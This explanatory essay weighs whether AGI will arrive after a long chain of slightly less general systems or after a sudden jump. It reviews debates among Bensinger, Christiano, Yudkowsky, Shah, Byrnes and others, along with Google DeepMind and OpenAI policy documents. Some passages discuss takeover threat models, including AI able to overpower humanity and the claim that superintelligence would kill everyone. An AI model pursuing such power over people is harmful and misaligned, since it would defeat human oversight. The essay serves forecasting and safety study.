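# Will AGI be preceded by a chain of slightly less general systems?

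## What the claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the range of cognitive work humans can, including work in fields new to it. People who expect such a system disagree about what will come just before it. Some expect a long run of systems, each slightly broader and better than the last, so that the final step to AGI will look much like the earlier ones. Others expect a large jump to AGI from systems that are much narrower or weaker.

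The clearest short statement of the first view comes from someone who doubted it, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AGI. In September and early October 2021, he took part in an online debate among AI researchers and funders about how AI would develop, which the participants published that December. He wrote that there might be facts he didn't know that would justify either of two conclusions. One was that AGI is mostly a bigger version of existing machine learning systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The other was that AGI will come at the end of a long line of systems, "each slightly less general and slightly less capable than its successor". Bensinger thought either conclusion would have to rest on facts about computer science and human cognition, not on a list of past inventions that failed to take over the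 world.

The conclusion about the chain, here called the gradual-predecessor claim, is separate from the conclusion about bigger versions of current systems, and from the dispute over whether Bensinger was right about the kind of fact required. Evaluating the claim requires first settling what "general" and "slightly" mean, and what a predecessor has to be able to do.

### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in place of human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as a book title for Ben Goertzel.

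Bensinger uses "AGI" to mean an AI whose abilities carry over to new sciences, as human abilities did. Humans do particle physics and biochemistry, though neither existed in the environment in which the human brain evolved. Whatever evolution built into the brain to solve older problems also works on them. By 2023 some people were already calling GPT-4 an AGI, so in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* Bensinger specified "STEM-level AGI", a system able to reason about all the hard sciences at roughly human level or better.

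*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". The paper divides cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, based on a standard theory of human intelligence. Each domain counts for 10% of a system's score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

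The choice between these definitions affects what people expect before they see any evidence. People who think of AGI as one underlying capacity tend to expect that a machine either has it or lacks it, while those who think of it as a full scorecard tend to expect machines to improve bit by bit. Neither expectation follows from the definition, since a system could in principle go from 30% to 100% in one step, and the capacity Bensinger describes could come in weak forms. Bensinger allowed for degrees, noting that human brains are not perfectly general and that AlphaZero, which learned several board games, is more general than AlphaGo, which played only Go.

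That concession also answers an objection from *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which rejects the well-educated adult as a yardstick because human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way". That may be true, but the gradual-predecessor claim requires only that one system can be more general than another.

The threshold chosen for AGI matters more. Burnell and colleagues propose ranking AI systems against a sample of adults on ten mental faculties. The threshold could be beating the median adult on all ten, or reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. Developers might build several generations of systems between those two thresholds, and a forecaster who uses the higher one would count all of them as predecessors.

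### Generality and skill

In their "Levels of AGI" framework, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined generality as the "range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", a definition quoted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The threshold matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose two systems attempt the same ten tasks, each marked out of 100. System A scores 100 on five tasks and 20 on the other five, while System B scores 60 on all ten.

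| System | Average score | Tasks at 50 or above | Tasks at 70 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| B's successor, with 70 on every task | 70 | 10 | 10 |

A and B have the same average score. With the bar at 50, B is twice as general as A. With the bar at 70, A is more general, because B can do none of the tasks. B's successor scores only ten points higher than B on each task, yet with the bar at 70 it can do all of them. So a system can be slightly less capable than its successor without being slightly less general, and Bensinger's sentence uses both phrases.

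Difficulty complicates the count further. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents with the same average score, 0.625, over six tasks. One gets something right on every task and the other fails two tasks outright, so the first looks broader. When the questions are sorted by difficulty, the second looks broader. It answers the easy questions reliably and does worse as they get harder, while the first is patchy at every level of difficulty and fails everything in one subject. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent fully general if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty. That level can be low, so an assistant that could do a very wide range of simple things and nothing harder would qualify. A history of AI could therefore contain a long chain of broad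 but weak systems, or of strong but narrow ones, whereas the gradual-predecessor claim describes a chain in which both breadth and skill approach AGI in small steps.

François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmark results measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data, without any general ability to reason; *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the argument. If the makers of system B had trained it on those ten tasks, its scores of 60 would be little evidence of how well it would do on other tasks, including the ones Bensinger draws from the sciences.

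Even when the tasks and scores are fixed, the method of combining the scores can determine whether a chain appears. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on the long-term storage of new memories, one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. A plain average lets strong domains make up for that zero, and it shows rapid progress between 2023 and 2025. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average on the ground that generality lies more in balance across domains than in isolated excellence. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, would put both models at zero. It would show no progress over the same period, then a sudden leap once the memory problem was fixed.

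### Four things a predecessor might be

The claim that AGI will have predecessors can mean that some weaker system will exist before it, that the steps from one system to the next will be small, that the systems just before AGI will already be able to do much of its work, or that people outside the laboratories will be able to see it coming. These are different claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

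It is close to a truism that some weaker system will precede AGI, since AlphaGo already qualifies. Nobody in the 2021 discussion denied this, and Bensinger agreed that the first AGIs would be poor compared with later ones. He disputed the further idea that the first AGI would be unimpressive compared with the best non-AGI system. If developers went from a system that could do a twentieth of the work in the hard sciences to one that could do all of it, a weaker system would have come first, but the step between the two would still be enormous.

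Small steps don't guarantee useful predecessors. Suppose successive versions of system B score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on each of ten tasks, and a job requires a score of 70 on all ten. The first four versions are useless for that job. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in an underlying ability produces a large change in what a system can achieve. The statistician I. J. Good expected something similar in 1959. He thought that probably no mechanical brain would be "really useful" until it was near a critical size, and that the transition from having no very good machine to having many would be short.

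Useful predecessors can also go unnoticed. A company might build a system that does most of a researcher's job, use it in-house for half a year to build a better one, and release only the better one. The public would then see a jump, even though the company's staff had seen the system in between. Developers can also overlook an ability in their own model without trying to hide anything. Partly for this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, supports releasing models gradually. Users will probably find abilities that the company missed, but only if the model is released.

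### How small is "slightly"?

"Slightly" has no clear meaning without a unit, and two are in common use. One is years of progress at the previous rate. If a measure had been improving by a steady amount each year and then gained twenty years' worth at once, that would be a twenty-year jump. The other is a multiple of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Forecasters often adjust this figure for better algorithms and call the result effective compute, so a method twice as efficient counts as twice the compute.

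The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the units. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a sudden fourfold gain is one year of progress. In a field where the relevant measure improves by 1% a year, the same gain is about 140 years of progress.

Choosing a unit also lets us count the steps in a "long chain". Shah and colleagues report a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson of the time between AI that could automate 20% of human cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate practically all of it. His median was three years, corresponding to a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. That increase takes four steps if each new system has ten times the effective compute of the last, or about thirteen if each has twice as much. Four systems in three years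 is not obviously a long chain, and it's far from clear that a tenfold step is slight.

Verbal scales are too coarse to show whether each system is only slightly less general than the next. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* defines levels of generality that run from mastery of a single task, where it places AlphaGo, to the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet share the middle level, with one level between them and the top. On that scale, the chain from these systems to AGI has two steps, however gradual the progress is.

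### Inputs and calendar time

Progress can also be smooth relative to its inputs but abrupt over calendar time. Rohin Shah, who had argued the gradualist side against Bensinger in 2021, was the lead author of Google DeepMind's April 2025 document, which assumes "approximate continuity". Under this assumption, general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. Shah and colleagues do not assume the same about progress over calendar time.

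The gap between the two opens once AI systems do the research. Shah and colleagues set out a simple model from growth economics. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of computers. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^γ

where *k* is a constant and γ (gamma) reflects how much better software speeds up the search for still better software, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If γ is above 1, every doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Take γ = 2, purely for illustration, and let the first doubling take five years. The next takes two and a half years, and the one after that fifteen months. The first five doublings fill almost ten years, and the following five fit into less than four months. Nothing has jumped in this story. Each doubling is the same size as the others, and only the dates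 bunch together.

It is uncertain whether γ exceeds 1, or equivalently, whether a quantity called the returns to research exceeds 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the median estimate is above 1, but not statistically significantly so. The model also ignores the computers needed to run experiments, which makes its predicted progress too fast, and holds the total stock of computers fixed, which makes it too slow.

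Shah and colleagues see "a significant chance" of a large discontinuous jump with respect to time if AI reaches expert level at machine learning research. They think approximate continuity would still hold, because research effort would also have increased sharply. They also allow for some surprises along the way, provided these are rare, confined to narrow abilities, and not so large that a model goes from hopeless to reliable at a task in a single step.

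This position is coherent, but once machine labour counts as an input, a forecaster can describe a year of dramatic change as continuous by pointing to how much work the machines did in it. Shah and colleagues answer that AI would also speed up safety work, so the preparation for each new system, measured in labour rather than months, need not shrink. That may hold inside a laboratory, but legislatures still need calendar time to act, and someone who wants to know whether the public will get several years' warning learns little from a curve plotted against inputs.

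The gradual-predecessor claim is about systems that people actually build, so it doesn't follow from capability rising smoothly with compute. If a developer trains its next model with a thousand times as much compute as its last, nobody may have built the intermediate systems, even though they were possible.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI adopted a form of the claim as company policy in 2025. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company used to see the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world, but now expects the first AGI to be only "one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

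Most of the statement is about the implications for safety. OpenAI argued that if AGI arrives abruptly, all anyone can do is practise for that moment and treat present systems with more caution than their power warrants. It described its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of this approach. If AGI arrives as one of a series, OpenAI argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing models to the public helps.

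This policy depends on two of the four things a predecessor might be. The earlier systems have to be useful enough for people to learn from using them, and the public has to see them. OpenAI gave no figure for the size of the steps. The blogger thezvi objected in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI progress is exponential, and that people who wait for observable effects will respond too late. The objection holds even if every step is small, because if progress is fast enough, the next system will already be running by the time people learn from the last one.

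OpenAI's chief scientist has since described the series in less reassuring terms. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) looked back over three years of reasoning models and expected the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". Pachocki called large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and said it is getting harder to know exactly how capable the systems are. These remarks are compatible with AGI being one point in a series, but they fit less well with the word "slightly". Pachocki also wrote that an AI does not have to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, and only has to surpass enough of them. If so, the system with the largest effect on the world may be one of AGI's predecessors.

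## How it differs from the claim that AGI is current machine learning scaled up

Bensinger presented two conclusions together, and people often argue for one by giving reasons for the other. The scaling claim is about method, namely that AGI will mostly be a bigger version of current machine learning systems. The gradual-predecessor claim is that people will build a sequence of slightly less general systems before AGI, whatever methods they use. A forecaster can accept both claims, either one alone, or neither.

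| | A long chain of slightly weaker systems comes first | A large jump comes first |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is current machine learning scaled up | Each model is somewhat bigger and better than the last | A bigger model crosses a threshold and gains many abilities at once |
| AGI needs something else | Many methods and components improve, and general ability accumulates | A new method quickly overtakes the existing systems |

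How strong this claim is depends on what counts as current machine learning. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as growing compute and data, learning and search to turn these into abilities, and new algorithms that use compute and data more efficiently. Their examples of a rival paradigm are systems that hardly learn at all and emulations of human brains. Someone who takes "scaled up" to mean the same language model with more chips is making a much stronger claim than someone who uses this broad definition.

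### Christiano and the first flight

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, holds both claims, at least if the scaling claim allows for ordinary improvements in algorithms. In the 2021 debate, published as a transcript by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he said he mostly saw a difference in degree between modern and future AI, and that improvements much like the current ones would probably account for the difference. As the AI community grew, he became more confident that transformative AI would be "a giant industry rather than an innovation". He also thought that GPT-3 could go on improving itself after a little engineering work, though he conceded that its computers would break before it worked out how to repair them.

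Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra debated this using the Wright brothers' first powered flight, at Kitty Hawk in 1903, as an analogy. In Cotra's summary, Christiano thinks new things first appear as poor prototypes and change the world only after a lot of investment and research. He thinks the Kitty Hawk moment has already happened for the kind of AI that will transform the world. Cotra's example was AlexNet, a 2012 neural network whose success at recognizing images helped start the boom in deep learning. On this view, everything since then corresponds to the decades in which engineers turned the Wright Flyer into the airliner.

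Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used the analogy differently, with the flight at Kitty Hawk standing for the arrival of AGI and AI to date standing for the earlier history of travel. He said, "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly." He added that the Flyer did not have to be made of completely different materials from earlier vehicles for its flight to be a new kind of event. So he could accept that AGI will have familiar parts and still expect a jump.

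Cotra replied that Kitty Hawk was a jump only in measures that almost nobody was trying to improve, such as height flown. Aircraft made no difference for years to measures that many people were working on, such as the cost of travelling a mile. This is a good reply if many people are also working on generality. They probably are by now, since Shah and colleagues describe thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year going into general AI capabilities.

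The flight analogy fits both accounts, so it can't settle whether the equivalent of the first flight has already happened. Bensinger came closer to the real disagreement when he said he could understand someone looking closely at GPT-3 and concluding that it was doing basically what humans do, only on a smaller scale. He thought that conclusion would be wrong but based on the right kind of reason. If GPT-3 and AGI are the same kind of thing, that first flight has already happened, but we still don't know how large the remaining steps are.

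### A chain built from many parts

Robin Hanson, an economist who has debated Yudkowsky on this since 2008, expects general ability to come from a great many separate modules, none of them decisive. In such a world, according to Bensinger, AI systems might produce most of the progress in biochemistry while people try for years to get similar help with aerospace engineering and fail. Bensinger thought AlphaZero, GPT-3 and the programs that learned Atari games were evidence against this picture.

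The reasoning behind it is clearest in *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, an essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and the far future. Tomasik compares intelligence to an economy because both come from many components interacting in complex ways. Flight and nuclear weapons depended on fairly simple physical principles, so a single insight could produce a jump, whereas a breakthrough in one industry improves only a small part of an economy.

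Tomasik illustrates the point with an economy made up of 100 equally important components. In one year, one of them grows by 10,000% and the others by 2%. The whole economy is then multiplied by

0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 2

This effect, which Tomasik presents as small, is a 35-year discontinuity, because an economy growing at 2% a year takes about 35 years to double. The example supports his conclusion better if the components limit each other. If output is the geometric mean of the components instead of their sum, the same breakthrough raises output by about 7%, a little over three years' growth. So Tomasik's conclusion requires many parts that cannot easily replace one another.

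Tomasik's examples of steps already taken are DeepMind's 2015 Atari player, which was more general than programs written for a single game, and GPT-2, which could do some rudimentary translation and summarizing without being trained for either. Both are neural networks, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He expects automation to spread through particular jobs, such as truck driving, and through the job of controlling other automated systems. He also says this default picture is probably wrong, because several unforeseeable shocks are likely along the way.

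If general ability is spread across many programs, it is not obvious which one is the AGI. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* imagined chief executives who leave many decisions to a range of AI systems, each with fairly narrow skills. The collection could take over more work every year in small steps while no single system became much more general, so the claim that AGI will have gradual predecessors would be true of the collection but not of the individual systems.

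Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect gradual progress, but their argument does not rely on scale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they describe progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality", where each rung lets people get computers to do more tasks for the same effort. Programmable computers replaced machines built for one purpose, machine learning replaced much hand-written code, and pretrained models reduced the need to train a new model for every task. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, stresses that on this view climbing the ladder is slow, messy work for a whole society, which buying more chips does not speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor's companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that their view is "not specific to large language models or any particular kind of AI".

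Only a handful of rungs separate single-purpose machines from language models, so the ladder is not a chain of slight steps. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case also concerns how slowly people put new technology to use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that they infer AI's continuity with past technologies from the gradual arrival of its effects, which does not follow. The objection seems right about AGI's predecessors, since a laboratory could make a large jump that the economy takes twenty years to absorb.

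According to the same forum commenter, Narayanan thinks AGI will take longer than people expect and will arrive only after people have used AI extensively in the real world. He said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Ordinary people could use such an assistant, so it would count as a useful, visible predecessor to AGI however it was built.

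### A bigger model that leaps

During the 2021 debate, Rohin Shah asked Bensinger whether he would change his mind if he became convinced that AGI was just regular AI scaled up. Shah guessed that Bensinger would not. After publication, a reader asked Bensinger a similar question, and he said he would still expect sudden leaps if something like GPT-3 scaled to AGI. One would come when the technology could first reason about messy physical environments. He wrote that steady improvement in a technology does not guarantee steady improvement in what it can reason about, and that even steady improvement in its reasoning would not guarantee steady effects on the world.

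The reader objected to "at all" because three existing systems might count as reasoning about the physical world, though badly. GPT-3 could continue a passage about a physical setting, MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned a model of its environment, and Tesla's Autopilot steered cars on real roads. Bensinger ruled out MuZero and Autopilot. He could see an argument for GPT-3, but did not think it was really doing what he had in mind.

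This position is hard to check without a test for what he had in mind. If poor reasoning counts, systems had already crossed the threshold by 2021. If it doesn't, a sceptic can always place the threshold just above the newest system. Still, Bensinger's reply shows that the scaling claim doesn't imply the gradual-predecessor claim. A developer could use the usual methods to make a model ten times as large and find that it could do a range of work its predecessor could not. Scaling experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

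Carl Shulman, another participant, gave a reason to expect scaling and gradual progress to go together. He argued that AI that helps with AI research will already speed up progress. Expecting a secret algorithm to also cause an unprecedented jump at exactly the same time, with no cruder version before it, means expecting a "separate, additional miracle". If growing compute is bringing AI to human level anyway, that timing would be a strange coincidence.

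Shulman's argument is weaker against a leap produced by scaling, because the same growth in compute that brings AI to human level takes it past the threshold, so no second event has to coincide with the first. Bensinger also rejected the argument for leaps produced by new algorithms. He thought an AI that can reason about the physical world in general can do AI research too, so whatever produces AGI starts the acceleration.

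### A new method that overtakes the old one

Yudkowsky rejected both claims in 2021. He told Christiano and colleagues that GPT-3 was not on a smooth continuum with AGI, and that natural selection, humans and AGI formed "an obvious set with each other". Christiano asked why modern AI and chimpanzees were not in the set as well. Yudkowsky also said that a few engineers with a textbook from the future could build a self-improving AI from an empty file within five person-years, and that they would throw the GPT code away on the textbook's advice.

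Yudkowsky's later argument depends less openly on a jump. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. They do not commit, in the book or its online supplement, to language models as the route to superintelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill and Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected in reviews that the argument still needs a sudden jump, because if capability rises gradually, people can test and correct their safety methods on slightly weaker systems.

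Defenders of the book replied that the argument depends only on a difference between AI that cannot overpower humanity and AI that can. People have to develop their methods on the first kind and get them right on the second, however many systems come in between. The book's warning is therefore compatible with a long chain, but the chain's length still matters, since practice on a system close to the dangerous one is presumably more useful than practice on a distant one.

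Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularize the term AGI, has a different reason for doubting that present systems lead to it. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, restates his 2014 "core AGI hypothesis" that creating AI with broad scope and a strong ability to generalize is qualitatively different from creating AI with much less of either. He says that most researchers around the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, worked from some version of this hypothesis. People drawn to the subject by the success of deep learning more often expect that improving networks step by step will lead to AGI.

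Goertzel calls language models "closed-scope" systems. They can do tasks like those described on the internet, and they look general because the internet describes more tasks than any one person can do. Humans keep adding new tasks, and the internet now describes many that nobody knew how to do a century ago. He concludes that incrementally improving language models is not a practical route to human-level AGI with realistic amounts of compute, although such models could be a significant component of an AGI system.

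In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which weakened the idea that AI is confined to what people already know. This does not show that plain 2023-style language models would have solved those problems with more compute, which is the route Goertzel rejected.

Goertzel also accepts that generality comes in degrees and that no real system will have unlimited generality. A project that combined language models with other components could therefore pass through weak, middling and strong versions. He rejects the scaling claim, but he rejects the claim of gradual predecessors only if those predecessors have to be language models alone.

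Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher who studies the brain, goes further. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never scale to superintelligence, but that a new, brain-like method will. His main evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, which he thinks runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. He guesses that the new method could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip. Once the method does anything that looks relevant to AGI, he expects researchers to need zero to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. He says *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast scenario, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He expects closing the gap to take at most two calendar years, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run is enough.

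The gap would be so short because the two kinds of system learn differently. Byrnes argues that language models get most of their power from imitating human text, so they become useful early and then run into the limits of existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Most of the work would go into making such a system useful at all. Once it can reach human level, a little more research and training should take it far beyond that.

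One reader asked about reinforcement learning on top of a language model, where the model tries many answers and learns from the ones that pass a check. A proof checker can check answers even to problems nobody has solved, so imitation need not limit what the model can do. The mathematical results of 2026 make this a strong objection to the idea of such a limit, at least where answers are easy to check. They are less of an objection to Byrnes's positive claim that a much more efficient method exists but hasn't been found yet.

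Byrnes also answers several objections that he associates with Christiano. One is that if a far better method existed, somebody would have found it already. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are at stake, but lists exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Another is that the advantages of machines, such as speed and easy copying, would make up for their weaknesses before they reached human level, making progress smoother. Byrnes replies that progress would be smooth only if some bottleneck let a system do impressive things but still held it back from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be.

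This is a fair challenge, though failing to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists. Another reader pointed out that several rival designs now match the transformer, the design behind most language models, without substantially exceeding it, and concluded that most gains come from scale. A third thought Byrnes underestimated how complicated the brain's algorithm is. Byrnes has mostly kept his view. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that the long run of algorithmic improvements in language models, so far as it is real, comes from their reliance on data and compute and would not apply to brain-like AI. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* was recorded after a newer version of the coding agent Claude Code had surprised the interviewer, but the two still discussed "brainlike AGI" as a qualitatively different next generation.

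Byrnes does expect predecessors of a sort. He thinks early versions of the new method would exist for years as toy models in papers and public code, but would be nearly useless and little noticed. He also expects language models to be better and far more common by then. This matters more for the gradual-predecessor claim than he allows, because the claim does not require each system to descend from the one before. If the best language models could already do nine-tenths of what AGI can do, a brain-like system that overtook them would be a fairly small step in generality, even though its method was radically different.

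Byrnes also considers the possibility that language models will themselves discover the new method. He doubts it, and says he is not sure he would care, because he is interested in what happens after the shift. But it would matter a great deal for the gradual-predecessor claim, because an AI that could invent AGI more or less by itself would be a very general predecessor.

### Two assumptions at Google DeepMind

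In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues list "current paradigm continuation" and "approximate continuity" as separate assumptions and give different reasons for each.

The reasons for expecting the current paradigm to continue are largely about the industry. Compute, data and better algorithms have produced most of the progress so far, and Shah and colleagues find it plausible that all three will keep growing at recent rates until about 2030. Companies have invested in the current approach and workers have trained for it. The cost of training the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024. While the approach keeps producing progress, investors have little reason to fund an untested one. But Shah and colleagues note that rising costs make a cheaper alternative more attractive. They know of no rival that is close to competitive, but admit that this is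 not decisive.

The argument for continuity is based instead on how large fields make progress. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many smaller ones. If progress needs all of the pieces, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one piece can substitute for another, total progress is a sum of many contributions, and a surprise in one of them tends to have little effect on the total. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first. None of this depends on neural networks, and it would apply equally to a field that was improving Hanson's modules.

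A change of paradigm would weaken this argument. Shah and colleagues say that a large enough shift might create "an entirely new set of subproblems" and a different rate of progress. The bottlenecks that slowed the old approach might not exist in the new one, and easy gains might be plentiful again. A record of smooth progress in language models would then be poor evidence about the next few years. Shah and colleagues say they would then have to fundamentally reconsider their plans. If the current paradigm stalled instead, their plans would fail less badly, because dangerous systems would take longer to arrive.

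Progress could be discontinuous even if the current paradigm continues. Shah and colleagues say a radically different training technique could fit their broad definition of the paradigm and still be a discontinuous improvement, though they think this unlikely. Their example is the transformer, which improves with scale along a different curve from the older LSTM networks. Byrnes uses the same comparison to argue that current scaling curves don't predict how the next method will improve. His brain-like AI would be a learning algorithm, so it might even fall within the current paradigm as Google DeepMind defines it.

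Shah and colleagues also mention a method that looked unpromising until it had enough data. In image recognition, transformers overtook the older convolutional networks only when researchers trained them on far more than the million images of the standard ImageNet collection. This gives some support to Byrnes's picture of a method that looks irrelevant until late. The support is limited because the transformers became better image recognizers, and researchers could find the crossover by varying the amount of data.

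### What researchers think about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence included a survey of researchers in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). Of 475 researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. The Decoder reports that 60% thought human-like thinking would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit symbols and rules.

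These numbers reflect who answered and when. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of respondents were academics and 19% came from companies. Academics have less access to the largest models, but also less of a financial stake in them. The survey dates from early 2025, before the AI mathematics of 2026, so it may not describe current opinion.

People can also disagree about what "current approaches" includes in the question about scaling. A researcher who doubts that more compute and data are enough, but expects new algorithms within deep learning to lead to AGI, would answer "unlikely" and still agree with Google DeepMind that the current paradigm will continue.

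None of this shows what the respondents expect just before AGI. Narayanan and Byrnes both deny that building bigger language models is the way to reach AGI. Narayanan expects people to have used AI extensively in the real world before AGI arrives, while Byrnes thinks the method that matters may look irrelevant until two years or less before superintelligence. A survey about predecessors would need to include a question about how much of a human's work the best AI will be able to do a year before the first AGI.

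## Which kinds of fact can count as evidence

A survey can show what researchers expect, but not whether they have good grounds. The participants in the 2021 debate spent much of their time arguing about what counts as good grounds. The gradualists treated the history of technology, in which they thought large leaps were rare, as significant evidence. Bensinger thought this history provides almost no evidence once you know the subject is general intelligence.

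### Ships, bridges and bombs

Bensinger began with points he considered common ground. History mostly looks like a well-designed game, in which players advance gradually and no level gives them overwhelming power over players one level below. But humans have already taken over the world through general intelligence, so the idea that machines might do the same shouldn't seem absurd. The human precedent doesn't settle the matter either, because AGI will arrive in a world that already has science and civilization, while humans did not.

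Bensinger then asked people to suppose that there is an algorithm, unlike current methods, that can reason about science as well as a person can and needs little compute. Whether researchers could reach such an algorithm is a fact about the world, so he compared a universe where they could with one where they couldn't. He saw no reason why ships or bridges should have grown more abruptly in the first. If they grew the same way in both, nobody can find out which universe they live in by measuring ships. Yudkowsky parodied the gradualists as observers at the time of the first hominids, recording how high each species flies and calculating how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere.

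In Bensinger's main example, an alien announces in 1800 that totally new physics will one day let people build a bomb that can level a city. The question is how likely the bomb is to also ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way. Bensinger thought the sizes of boats and buildings would be almost no help here, because the bomb works by a different mechanism from anything known in 1800. Even rough and uncertain physics would be much more useful.

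Readers of the published debate, *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, tried to do better using what people knew in 1800. One argued that meteors hit the Earth and volcanoes erupt without setting off a chain reaction, and that no concentration of material in the ground has blown up the planet. Another replied that a universe in which any nuclear explosion set fire to the air would have looked exactly the same in 1800. The argument from meteors also relies on a base rate, but its cases are violent releases of energy instead of boats. So the example is more an objection to using irrelevant history than to using history at all.

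Bensinger's bookshop analogy supports a stronger conclusion. In it, someone in a bookshop worries that it won't have the book they want, because most shops don't sell books. Once they know it is a bookshop, Bensinger wrote, "the base rate just goes out the window". By the same reasoning, once you know that people are doing something like inventing a new human, you shouldn't give much weight to how often inventions in general take over the world.

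But the shopper still needs a base rate for how often bookshops have the book, and they can estimate it because they have been in many bookshops. For AGI, the human species is the only comparable case anyone has observed. Yudkowsky grouped AGI with humans and natural selection, but admitted that the three differ too much, and that the data are too scarce, for proper forecasting from that group.

### Why first versions might be weak

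Bensinger also challenged the idea that new things generally start out as poor prototypes. He couldn't see what physical mechanism would produce such a law. A thing's impact is not a simple physical property, so he expected the power of the first aircraft, the first atomic bomb and the first AGI to depend on the details of how flight, fission and general intelligence work.

A reader of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* suggested, as a partial explanation, that some inventors have a theory to work from and others don't. Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam engine, which pumped water poorly, in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot described the ideal cycle for a heat engine. Early builders worked mostly by trial and error, and their engines were extremely inefficient. The physicists of the Manhattan Project could calculate the maximum yield of a bomb before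 they built one, and their first device worked. The reader concluded that the first nuclear weapons were close to the best physically possible, given the industry behind them. That seems exaggerated, since the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than 2% of its uranium, though it was still powerful enough to destroy a city.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks AI is more like the steam engine. In Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, he compares the present to the time when engineers could build heat engines but nobody had worked out the physics behind them. If he is right, the first AGI will probably be crude, with a lot of room for improvement. But Bensinger had already agreed that the first AGIs would be poor compared with later ones, and a crude AGI could still be far ahead of everything before it. A theory that came late could also cause a leap, if a large industry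 learned from it what it had been doing wrong.

### Shah's starting estimate

Shah asked Bensinger to suppose that new discoveries in a great many fields very rarely have a large immediate impact. Shah preferred to infer that some unknown cause makes such impacts rare, and to expect that cause to apply to AI too until we learn otherwise. The alternative was to conclude that fields simply differ, so nothing follows for AI. Bensinger agreed that Shah's argument had a valid form, but doubted it was strong enough to make a sudden leap to AGI seem absurd.

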